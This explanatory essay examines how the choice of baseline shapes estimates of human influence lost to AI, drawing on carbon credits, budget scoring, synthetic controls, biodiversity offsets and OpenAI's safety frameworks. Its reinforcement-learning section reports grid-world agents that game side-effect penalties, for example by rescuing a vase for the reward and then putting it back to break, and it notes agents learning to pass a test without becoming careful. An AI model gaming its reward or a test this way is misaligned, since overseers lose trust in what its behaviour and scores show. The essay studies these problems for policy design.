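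The causes may also become impossible to tell apart. A company could use profits from AI to lobby for a trade agreement, move work abroad under that agreement, and spend the savings on more AI. Its offshoring and its use of AI would then each have partly caused the other.

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim with reasoning and historical examples, but they do not estimate how strong the feedback is. For labour's share, Grossman and Oberfield expected the opposite, because its long stability suggested to them that powerful forces push it back after a shock. If capital's share rises, for instance, inventors have more reason to find ways of using less capital. This would make *k* negative in the formula. If *k* were −0.5, a direct loss of 3 points would shrink to 2.

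But they were writing before ChatGPT, and one of the stabilizing forces they discuss is the invention of new tasks that only people can do. If AI can do the new tasks too, that force disappears. Even if labour's share does tend to recover, it doesn't follow that political influence would too.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend looking for early signs of feedback, including AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. A monitor could also check whether a fall in one indicator leads to falls in others over the next few years, and whether those falls are larger than they used to be. If they are, people have reason to act quickly, even if nobody can say how much of the loss AI caused.

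## How each baseline can be manipulated

Measuring how much influence people have lost to AI involves many judgements on which honest analysts disagree. An analyst who wants a particular answer can often reach it without falsifying anything, by making each judgement in the way that favours that answer.

Suppose an indicator of human influence stands at 50 and would stand at 53 without AI, so AI has lowered it by three points. An AI developer benefits if the no-AI baseline is set too low. If its analysts put the baseline at 51, the loss attributed to AI shrinks to one point, and if they put it at 49, AI appears to have increased human influence. A critic of AI benefits if the baseline is set too high, since a baseline of 57 raises the loss to seven points. A government that has weakened unions or local councils also benefits from a high baseline, because each point added to AI's share is subtracted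 from the decline that would have happened without AI, for which voters might blame the government.

With a historical baseline, a critic can make the loss of human influence look larger by choosing a base year when the indicator was at its peak, and a developer can make it look smaller by choosing one when the indicator was unusually low.

Estimates of lost human influence are too new to have a record of manipulated baselines. But people have sold credits, made pledges and passed laws based on projections for years, and outsiders have checked some of those projections.

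### Forest-carbon projects

The REDD+ scheme (short for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation") lets project developers sell a carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they keep out of the atmosphere by protecting tropical forest. The number of credits depends on

avoided deforestation = predicted deforestation − observed deforestation

The developers have usually made the prediction themselves, often by extending past rates. A developer who predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares and then loses 100 can claim to have saved 900. If only 150 hectares would have been lost without the project, it saved 50.

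West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, compared such predictions with synthetic controls, which they built from other forest areas in the same country that had faced similar pressure. They studied 27 projects in six countries. Of the 26 sites they kept, six showed some evidence that the project had reduced deforestation. The regional averages were far below the predictions:

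| Projects in | Predicted deforestation, hectares a year | Estimated reduction, hectares a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 3,661 | 686 |
| Colombia | 2,550 | 49 |
| Africa (three countries) | 2,700 | 412 |

The Colombian and African reductions were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Peruvian reduction was borderline, but it rose to 1,269 hectares and became clearly significant when West and colleagues chose the control areas differently.

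Eighteen of the projects had published enough information to calculate credits. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the synthetic controls as baselines, only 5.5 million, or 6.2 per cent, represented real reductions in emissions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions.

West and colleagues suggest three reasons why the predictions were too high. Developers may have honestly expected alarming past trends to continue. They usually fixed their predictions for ten years, whatever happened in the meantime. And some may have inflated them to sell more credits. The comparison shows that the predictions were too high, but not which developers were acting in good faith. An earlier study had found projects in Brazil that based their predictions on the years before 2004, when deforestation was very high. The government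 then reduced it sharply, so those projects probably got credit for the effects of public policy.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) replied that the synthetic controls were unreliable too, and called for West and colleagues to retract or heavily revise their paper. The critics had interests of their own, but their objections are specific enough to check. Several of the critics worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra, the organisation that certifies the projects.

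If satellites detect a fraction *d* of real deforestation and wrongly report a fraction *f* of standing forest as lost, the measured difference in deforestation between two areas of equal size is the true difference multiplied by (*d* − *f*). A study of drier African regions implies that *d* was 0.19 and *f* 0.08, so a project that saved 100 hectares there would appear to have saved 11. In wet tropical forests, where the data's creators report values of 0.83 and 0.002, it would appear to have saved about 83. Mitchard and colleagues note that correcting for the African error rates could raise the benefit in that region well above what developers had predicted. This is hard to believe, since the developers earned more for every extra hectare they predicted.

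The objections to the matching are stronger. One Congolese project existed to keep loggers out of a concession that covered its whole area, yet none of the four areas in its synthetic control had any logging concession. West and colleagues also used a filter that favoured control areas with similar deforestation nearby. When Mitchard and colleagues removed it, the result reversed for seven project areas. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its synthetic control to 2,500 hectares more.

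Finally, they found two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared the benefits with the number of credits developers expected rather than the smaller number actually issued, and had counted some deforestation from before the projects began. Correcting both errors raises the share of credits with a real benefit from the published 6.1 per cent to 9.8 per cent. About nine in ten credits therefore still represent no real benefit, unless the satellite and matching problems hid much of what the projects achieved.

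Later studies suggest that they did not conceal most of it. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries and, according to Eos' *REDD Results and Realities*, could verify 13.2 per cent of the credits. It also used synthetic controls, so its result may share some of the same weaknesses. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that credits were oversold about tenfold, but that many projects did slow deforestation. Similarly, AI might have increased human influence in some field even if its developers claimed ten times the true gain.

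### Turkey's climate pledge

Governments can also benefit from a gloomy projection. Under the Paris Agreement, some countries measured their promised emissions cuts against a business-as-usual projection instead of an earlier year's emissions. In 2015 Turkey projected that its greenhouse gas emissions would reach 1,175 million tonnes in 2030, and pledged to cut that figure by up to 21 per cent, to 929 million. It was then emitting about 475 million tonnes a year, so the pledge allowed its emissions to almost double.

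The projection put Turkey's 2020 emissions at about 670 million tonnes, or about 600 million with the promised measures. Turkey emitted about 525 million. The projection was too high mainly because it assumed growth of roughly 7 per cent a year from 2015, about twice the average since 1990. The pandemic doesn't explain the gap, because emissions were even lower in 2019.

In 2022 the government raised its pledge to 41 per cent but still measured it against the 2015 projection. The new target of about 695 million tonnes was far below business as usual but about a third above 2020 emissions.

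Turkish officials may have sincerely expected faster growth, and some of the shortfall may be due to policies that worked. But once a projection has turned out too high, a government that wants its pledge to be easy to meet has little reason to correct it.

### One law with two costs

Later figures could contradict Turkey's projection. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the American budget law of 2025, got two opposite scores without any disagreement about a forecast. The law extended many tax cuts from 2017 that were due to expire at the end of 2025. A "current law" baseline assumes that these cuts would have expired, while a "current policy" baseline assumes that they would have continued.

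| Baseline | Effect on federal deficits, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|
| Current law | $3,394 billion higher |
| Current policy | $366 billion lower |

Both totals come from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) published the first in July, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reports the second. The totals differ by $3,760 billion because their baselines differ by that amount. Changing the meaning of "without AI" changes the loss of human influence attributed to AI in the same way.

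The second baseline came from adjustments made by the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, not from the agency, according to *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter from the Congressional Budget Office's director about the Senate's version of the bill. The adjustments extended 26 provisions of the 2017 act, according to another Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimate. The choice mattered because the procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority restricts measures that add to deficits in later years. The letter says that the tax part of the bill would increase deficits after 2034 when measured against current law, but not when measured against the chairman's baseline.

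Each baseline had defenders. In a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, White House budget director Russ Vought accused fiscal watchdogs of misleading the public by not assuming that existing tax policy would continue. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* calls current law the more appropriate choice. A household that wants to know whether its tax bill will change may reasonably compare it with what it pays now, but a lender trying to work out how much more the government will borrow because of the law needs to know what would have happened if Congress had done nothing.

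Switching between baselines can hide a cost altogether. Some of the law's new tax breaks, such as those for tips and overtime pay, expire in 2028, so the official score leaves out what they would cost after that. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites a projection that making these breaks permanent would add $1.5 trillion to deficits. If a later Congress extended them and measured the extension against current policy, that cost would not appear in the second score either.

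A public agency could do something similar by introducing an AI system as a one-year trial. It could report only a small loss of human influence because the trial will end. If it then made the system permanent, it could count the trial as part of the baseline and report no loss.

### Searching for a convenient synthetic control

A synthetic control looks harder to manipulate, because an algorithm picks the weights. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) tested how much freedom the analyst still has by varying only which of the affected unit's earlier values the algorithm uses to choose the weights. They tried seven options: all of them, the first three-quarters, the first half, the odd-numbered values, the even-numbered values, the average of all of them, and just the first, middle and last.

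They then generated 10,000 artificial data sets with 20 units each, in which the event had no effect. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, any single option will wrongly detect an effect in 5 per cent of data sets. With 12 earlier periods, at least one of the seven options wrongly detected an effect in about 14 per cent. An analyst who tried all seven and published the most striking result would therefore nearly triple her chance of a false discovery. If the seven results had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent.

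Even with 400 earlier periods, the rate was between 13 and 15 per cent. When Ferman and colleagues added invented events to real American records of wages and employment, the rate was between 13 and 26 per cent with 12 earlier periods.

Choosing weights by the average of all earlier values worked especially badly, because units with very different histories can have the same average. In one set of simulations with 12 earlier periods, this method put more than 80 per cent of the weight on units that didn't belong in the comparison. Excluding this option and the one with only three values reduced false discoveries, especially when the record was long. Accepting only versions that closely matched the earlier data did not reliably help.

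Ferman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers use only options that include more earlier values as the record gets longer, and report several versions. They also suggest combining the versions into a single test, because claiming an effect whenever any one version detects it brings back the original problem, and requiring every version to detect it means missing many real effects.

They applied this advice to a published study of how oil and gas discoveries affected national income. For Equatorial Guinea, all 14 versions they tried found a significant effect. For Ecuador, all 14 matched the earlier data well, but only two found a significant effect, and the original study had used neither. The combined test gave a probability of 3.1 per cent for Equatorial Guinea and 30.8 per cent for Ecuador, so only the Equatorial Guinea result counts as evidence of an effect.

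An AI developer could do the opposite and search for a version in which a real loss is no longer significant. An analyst has even more freedom in choosing the donor pool. In the study of mathematics papers, for example, the estimated surge depended heavily on whether the donors included physics.

### Are comparisons with the past safer?

An analyst makes fewer choices when comparing the present with an earlier year than when estimating a world without AI. Readers can see the most important choice, the base year, in a phrase like "since 1970", but they can't tell from "compared with a world without AI" which curve the analyst used or when the pre-AI period began.

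The base year still matters a great deal. Labour's share of American GDP was 56.8 per cent in 2023, according to the Penn World Table. The loss since earlier years varies tenfold:

| Base year | Labour's share, per cent | Loss by 2023, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 62.8 | 6.0 |
| 1970 | 64.9 | 8.1 |
| 2010 | 58.6 | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 57.6 | 0.8 |

A critic could choose 1970 as the base year and a developer 2010, and both would quote correct figures. A peak year is a particularly misleading base because peaks are usually partly due to chance. If an indicator had always fluctuated between 58 and 62 with no trend, comparing it with one of its peaks would almost always show a loss.

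But the critic can't claim a loss of more than about eight points from this series, because the share was never much higher than in 1970. A projection has no such limit, and the four lines drawn earlier through the same data give no-AI baselines for 2030 ranging from 45.6 to 57.0 per cent. Publishing the whole series also lets readers see whether the base year was chosen to suit the argument, and averaging several years for the baseline makes it harder to exploit one unusual year.

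The choice of indicator is harder to check. A critic could report union membership, which has halved since 1983. A developer could report how many comments citizens send to government agencies, which AI may increase just by making them easier to write. Both indicators have something to do with influence, and readers of either report couldn't tell which others the author had looked at and left out.

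An interested party can also exploit changes in measurement. Mitchard and colleagues note that a new satellite and a new method caused a large rise in detected forest loss after 2012, so a comparison of 2010 with 2015 would show a rise in deforestation that came only from better detection. Statistics on human influence have the same weakness, as the Census Bureau's new question about AI use and the revisions to labour's share have shown. An interested party can quote whichever version suits it, even if nobody has changed the data dishonestly.

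A historical baseline is therefore harder to manipulate, but mostly when it is used to measure the total loss. A critic who blames AI for the whole fall since 1970 in effect uses the 1970 value as a no-AI baseline, which makes the very optimistic assumption that human influence would not have fallen without AI.

### Safeguards

Registering a method in advance means publishing it, with a date, before anyone can know what result it will give. This prevents an analyst from trying several versions and reporting only one. Ferman and colleagues noted in 2018 that no site existed for registering synthetic control studies, and that researchers often have all the data before they could register anything. Most of the figures for 2022 to 2025 already exist, so a plan registered now can be fully convincing only for later years. Registration also doesn't remove bias built into the method, so a developer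 can still register an unfairly gloomy projection.

Freezing a dated projection keeps people from adjusting it once they see the outcome. If someone published a no-AI baseline for 2030 today, they could not lower it in 2030 to make AI's effect look smaller. But freezing also preserves errors that favour the people who made the projection, as happened when the forest projects froze their predictions for ten years and Turkey kept its projection for at least seven.

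One way round this is to freeze the formula but let its inputs change. For example, the analyst might decide in advance how far the baseline should fall in a recession. She would then need inputs that AI doesn't affect. If the formula lowers the baseline by half a point for each extra point of unemployment, and AI raises unemployment by two points, the baseline falls by one point and hides that much of AI's effect. West and colleagues favour a similar approach for forests, where the baseline follows deforestation in control areas, but they warn that someone could deliberately damage those areas to make a project look better. When a frozen projection has clearly failed, its owner can publish a new one and explain the difference, as long as the old one remains available.

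Having independent modellers set the baseline removes the most direct conflict of interest. West and colleagues propose that governments, not project developers, should set baselines for whole regions. Third World Network, a campaign group, reports that Verra published a new method in November 2023 under which Verra itself would manage how baselines are set. This takes the job away from the sellers, but Verra also has a financial interest because it charges fees on the credits it issues.

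The US Congressional Budget Office is independent, yet a politician chose one of its baselines. If an independent body estimates how AI has affected human influence, the law should also specify which world without AI it must use for comparison. Otherwise, anyone who can change the body's instructions can alter its estimate by choosing a different baseline.

Publishing a range of models makes it harder to present one convenient result as the only one, but the models must answer the same question. The two scores of the budget law answer different questions, so their average, an increase in deficits of about $1.5 trillion, is meaningless. A developer could also add three pessimistic models to lower the middle of the range, so the list of models should be part of the registered method.

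Testing each model on years withheld from the fitting, as Nee and colleagues did for mathematics papers, can help to decide which models to list. The dispute over forests shows that the result depends heavily on the pass mark. West and colleagues accepted a synthetic control if its error at the end of the withheld period was below 0.5 per cent of the project's area. Mitchard and colleagues found that ten project areas had lost less than 0.5 per cent of their area in total before the project began, so an error as large as the deforestation would have passed. They instead required the largest gap to be less than a fifth of the deforestation in the project area by the end, and the typical error in the withheld years to be less than five times the error in the years used for fitting. Only 6 of 30 areas passed both tests.

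For human influence, the pass mark should depend on the size of the effect the analyst hopes to detect. A model that misses the withheld years by three points cannot establish that AI caused a three-point loss. The analyst also must not use the withheld years to choose a model. If she tries forty models and keeps the one that predicts those years best, she can no longer use them to test it.

These safeguards work better together. Suppose an indicator now stands at 50, and an independent body registers five models of it. The body promises to publish every model that predicts the withheld years to within a point. The models give no-AI baselines of 47, 52, 53, 54 and 58, but the first and last fail the test. With all five models, the estimated effect of AI ranged from a gain of three points to a loss of eight. With the remaining three, it is a loss of two to four points. A developer will still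 quote the lowest loss and a critic the highest, but neither can cite the body's work for the discarded estimates.

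## What each baseline encourages when people are judged by it

Even if nobody cheats and every baseline is exactly right, the choice between baselines matters, because people who are rewarded for staying close to a baseline change what they do. AI safety researchers ran into this problem when they tried to train AI agents not to cause damage, and conservation officials ran into it when they let developers compensate for cleared habitat. Neither group was studying human influence, so applying their findings to it is an analogy.

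### Training an agent to leave things alone

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by giving it a numerical reward for completing a task. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can't list everything the agent should leave alone, but she can subtract a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)

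The number β sets how heavily changes count. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, which builds on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

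They tested these in small grid worlds. One is a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three ways of measuring distance, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the world could never return to its starting state once the customer had eaten it. The third measure gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, so it had no effect. With the other two baselines the agent left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway.

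In the second world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a change under the inaction baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put it back on the belt to break.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is worth 50 points and the agent loses one point for every step on which the vase is intact but would otherwise have been broken. If the penalty applies for 15 steps, an agent that keeps the vase safe ends with 35 points, while one that puts it back soon after collecting the reward keeps nearly all 50.

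The starting-state baseline worked well for the vase because the vase was intact at the start. It failed for the sushi because it prevented a change that somebody wanted. Neither baseline indicates whether a change is welcome.

The agent's behavior also depended on how distance from the baseline was measured. With the inaction baseline, the agent always put the vase back if the penalty applied to any change, but kept it safe if the penalty applied only to irreversible losses. In the second case it could still have put the vase back, so it had lost no options.

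The stepwise baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. The agent is penalised for each action only once, when it acts, and the rescued vase is part of the baseline from then on. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a vase on a belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts, one in which the agent stops after its latest action and one in which it stops just before that action.

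### Problems with doing nothing

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that inaction is sometimes dangerous. If an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related weakness. An agent driving along a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because in the baseline the car would have crashed and spilled it anyway.

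Undoing an earlier action can also be right. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from later work by Krakovna, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing it doesn't reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues want agents to undo the means to an end, such as an open door, without undoing the end, such as a rescued vase. They found no baseline that did this.

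They add that when small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost anything the agent does will take the world far from the baseline. A heavy penalty for that distance then stops the agent from acting at all, and a light one fails to prevent real damage.

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent compares its plan with inaction over a limited period. The agent would still have a reason to close the door, but it would have no reason to reverse changes from long ago. Reversing them could cause severe harm because other people may have made decisions that rely on them. However, the agent would ignore any damage that appears after the period ends.

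Companies now also handle side effects with written instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October 2026 version includes a principle on controlling side effects and telling users about them.

### From conveyor belts to councils

Each of the three baselines has a rough counterpart for human influence.

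| Baseline for an agent | Counterpart for human influence | What it may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A past year | Blocking changes that people want |
| Inaction | A world where AI never spread | Reversing gains that came from AI |
| Stepwise inaction | Last year's world, carried forward without this year's new AI | Accepting many small losses |

Suppose a minister's job depends on keeping the share of local decisions made by elected councillors at its 1995 level. Residents then vote in a referendum to allocate school places by lottery, which they think is fairer than letting councillors decide. That share falls, so the minister has a reason to overrule the residents, much as the agent took away the customer's sushi. If a ministry had instead quietly taken over the decision, blocking the change would have protected people's influence. A government that uses a past year as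 its standard therefore needs a way to find out whether people wanted a change.

Using a world without AI as the baseline creates a different incentive. Suppose tenants who contest an eviction win 40 cases in 100 with AI's help and would win 30 without it. A housing authority rewarded for keeping the win rate close to the no-AI value, whether above or below it, would gain by making evictions harder to contest until tenants won only 30. A rule that counted only losses would not reward the authority for this, but it would not penalize it either, because the AI-attributable loss would still be zero.

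The analogy has limits. An agent in a grid world maximizes a single number, while a minister also has to think about voters, courts and journalists. No one person decides how far AI spreads, so a penalty may fall on someone who could have done little to change that.

### Ten losses of one point

The stepwise baseline looks like the best of the three in the belt experiments, but an annual review that uses it could miss a large loss. For example, a regulator might track an indicator that starts at 60 and has no background trend, and approve each year's new AI systems if they lower it by no more than one point compared with the same year without them.

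| Year | Without that year's new AI | With it | Loss that year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 59 | 58 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 56 | 55 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 51 | 50 | 1 | 10 |

The regulator approves the new systems every year, and after ten years people have lost ten points. At the tenth review, the score for a world without that year's AI is only 51, because it already includes the nine earlier losses.

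The original stepwise penalty doesn't have quite this flaw, since an agent that causes ten losses of one point is penalized for all ten, though it may still cause them if each brings a larger reward. The flaw comes from applying the pass mark afresh each year. The regulator could fix this by also limiting the total loss across years. With a limit of five points, it would refuse any further loss after year 5. If it subtracted gains from the total, an agency that restored human review would get credit for the repair, unlike the agent that closed the door.

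The yearly review would still miss delayed losses. Suppose an agency starts letting AI make some decisions in year 1 and stops training people to make them. Influence falls by 0.2 points at once, and by another 3 points in year 6, when the last experienced officials retire. Those officials would be gone even without the AI introduced in year 6, so that year's review records no loss and the running total stays at 0.2. To count the 3 points, the regulator would have to forecast them in year 1, as Krakovna and colleagues do for the vase on the belt, or compare year 6 with a world in which the agency had never adopted the AI.

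### Offsets that lock in a decline

Conservation policy has a longer record of judging people against a world that is expected to get worse. Many governments let developers who clear habitat compensate by protecting or restoring habitat elsewhere, which is called a biodiversity offset. The usual aim is "no net loss". Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, note that this loss can be measured against either a historical or a counterfactual baseline.

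As with forest-carbon credits, the developer's credit for protecting habitat depends on an assumed decline, called the crediting baseline.

In a hypothetical region, a developer wants to clear a 50-hectare site that would otherwise be safe. She offers to protect 100 hectares of forest elsewhere, which officials assume is shrinking by 4.2 per cent a year. At that rate, about half of it would be gone in 16 years, so officials credit her with saving about 50 hectares, enough to let her clear the site.

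| After 16 years | Site | Other forest | Total, hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, forest shrinks by 4.2% a year | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Deal | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| No deal, forest shrinks by 0.84% a year | 50 | 87 | 137 |

If the assumption is right, the deal causes no net loss, since 100 of the original 150 hectares remain either way. But under the deal the developer clears 50 hectares for certain, whereas the decline without it was only a forecast, and a new law or lower farm prices might have stopped it. If the forest was shrinking only a fifth as fast as officials assumed, the deal leaves the region with 37 fewer hectares than it would otherwise have had.

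The rate of 4.2 per cent is the steepest that Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015) found when they examined offset policies across Australia in *Locking in loss*. Every jurisdiction gave credit for preventing losses, but few stated their baseline explicitly. On average, the baselines implied by the jurisdictions' calculations were more than five times steeper than the recent rate of woody vegetation loss. A steep baseline could be justified if the remaining vegetation were deteriorating quickly, but Maron and colleagues did not find such rapid deterioration where they could separate the assumed decline in condition from the assumed decline in area. They concluded that the policies risked "locking in" biodiversity decline.

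The same thing can happen at the site the developer clears, because she owes less compensation if officials assume the site was deteriorating anyway. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (2025) warns that "whatever is assumed will become the reality".

This can cause harm even without inflated projections, which some sellers of forest-carbon credits may have used. Bull, Maron and colleagues (2015) argue in *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies* that even soundly designed policies can give people a reason to entrench the background decline or make it worse. For instance, if a government banned clearing in the invented region's forest, the forest would be safe, so protecting it would earn no credit. A government that wants development to go ahead might therefore prefer to leave the forest at risk.

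### A no-AI baseline that falls every year

Many of the trends that weakened human influence before AI could continue, so a no-AI baseline may fall every year. Suppose it falls from 50 to 40 over twenty years, and a law only prohibits AI from pushing influence below it. If the indicator falls with the baseline, people lose ten points of influence, but nobody has broken the law or has to act, because every annual report correctly lists the AI-attributable loss as zero.

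Allowing gains in one field to cancel losses in another would make this worse. Suppose that without AI, people's influence over benefit decisions would fall from 50 to 40, while their influence over planning would stay at 50. A government uses AI to help claimants challenge officials, which keeps their influence at 50, but lets another AI system take over planning decisions, which lowers influence there to 40. Average influence falls to 45, just as it would have without AI, so AI's net effect is zero. But without AI, a later government might have stopped the decline in influence over benefits by changing the law. Now it would have to take planning decisions back from an AI system, which could be harder if the planners have left.

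Such a law also gives a government less reason to deal with the background trends. If the government reformed the bureaucracy and the no-AI baseline stayed at 50, any loss from its own use of AI would become visible. If it let the baseline fall, it could use more AI without breaking the law.

### Using one baseline for blame and another for the target

A defender of the no-AI baseline can reply that it is meant to show what AI caused and need not determine how much influence people should have. Some offset policies already set a target above the baseline. According to Pannell Discussions, South Australia aims for benefits 10 per cent greater than the damage, to try to prevent long-term decline.

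A small margin doesn't help much if the baseline is falling quickly. With a 10 per cent margin, the developer in the invented region would need about 55 hectares of credit, so she would have to protect about 110 hectares of forest instead of 100. The site and forest together would still shrink from 160 hectares to 110, compared with about 105 without the deal.

A more complete separation would set the target at a fixed level and use the no-AI baseline only to divide responsibility for meeting it. For example, a law could require an indicator of human influence to stay at 50 or above. If it fell to 45 and AI had caused two of the five missing points, the organisations using AI would have to restore two and the government three. The law would need to name both the organisations and the government, because organisations responsible only for AI's part have no reason to restore the rest.

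AI researchers have made a similar distinction between testing agents and training them. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a set of test worlds for side effects and graded agents against what would have happened if they had done nothing. They warned against training agents on the same measure, because the agents could learn to pass that particular test without becoming careful in general. They consider the choice of the best training baseline an unsolved problem and write that "every baseline has its disadvantage". A monitor could likewise use the no-AI baseline to study AI's effects but refuse to reward ministers by it.

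Choosing the target involves values as well as evidence. The Conversation's *Biodiversity offsets solving the habitat saving equation* says there is no right or wrong baseline for an offset, because the choice depends partly on how much people value biodiversity compared with economic development. It also says governments should be open about what they want to achieve. Even if a government knew exactly how much influence people would have without AI, it would still have to decide whether that was enough.

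### Fixed years and moving comparisons in AI safety rules

AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether a new model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. It rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risks if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is researchers' work and the pace of progress in 2024.

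The 2021 clause combines features of both kinds of baseline. It fixes a past year, but the comparison is counterfactual because it concerns what a novice could do now with that year's tools. This is similar to comparing with a world in which AI had stayed at an earlier level.

A fixed baseline year prevents the problem of the yearly reset. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and each of ten successive models adds two percentage points. Each model looks almost harmless compared with the one before it, but the tenth adds 20 points compared with the tools of 2021.

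OpenAI also uses a moving comparison when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. It considers the risk from other developers' models that have already crossed the same threshold. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

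A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a dangerous model may prevent little harm if anyone can already use a rival's equally dangerous one. But every developer can make this argument about the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on an invented scale and a rival's score 60. OpenAI could lower its own to 61, and then to 41 if another company released a model with safeguards that scored 40. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but only if OpenAI measures the increase in risk from a fixed point. If it measures each change against a world that already contains the rivals' models, every increase could look small.

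OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, keeps the 2021 wording for the second of its three risk tiers. The lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but gives no year. Search engines now include AI-written answers, so a model could fit both tiers if it had little advantage over them but gave novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did.

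The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company considered the framework out of date and was rewriting it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify its new model. A fixed baseline year such as 2021 will also become harder to use in experiments, because fewer novices will know how to work with only that year's tools.

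In December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a reference point that moves with people's abilities. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human capabilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers could adjust these limits as safety techniques become more trusted and as human capabilities change. The limits' effect would depend heavily on whether "human capabilities" means what people can do with AI or without it. If it includes AI tools, each better tool could raise the limit for the next one.
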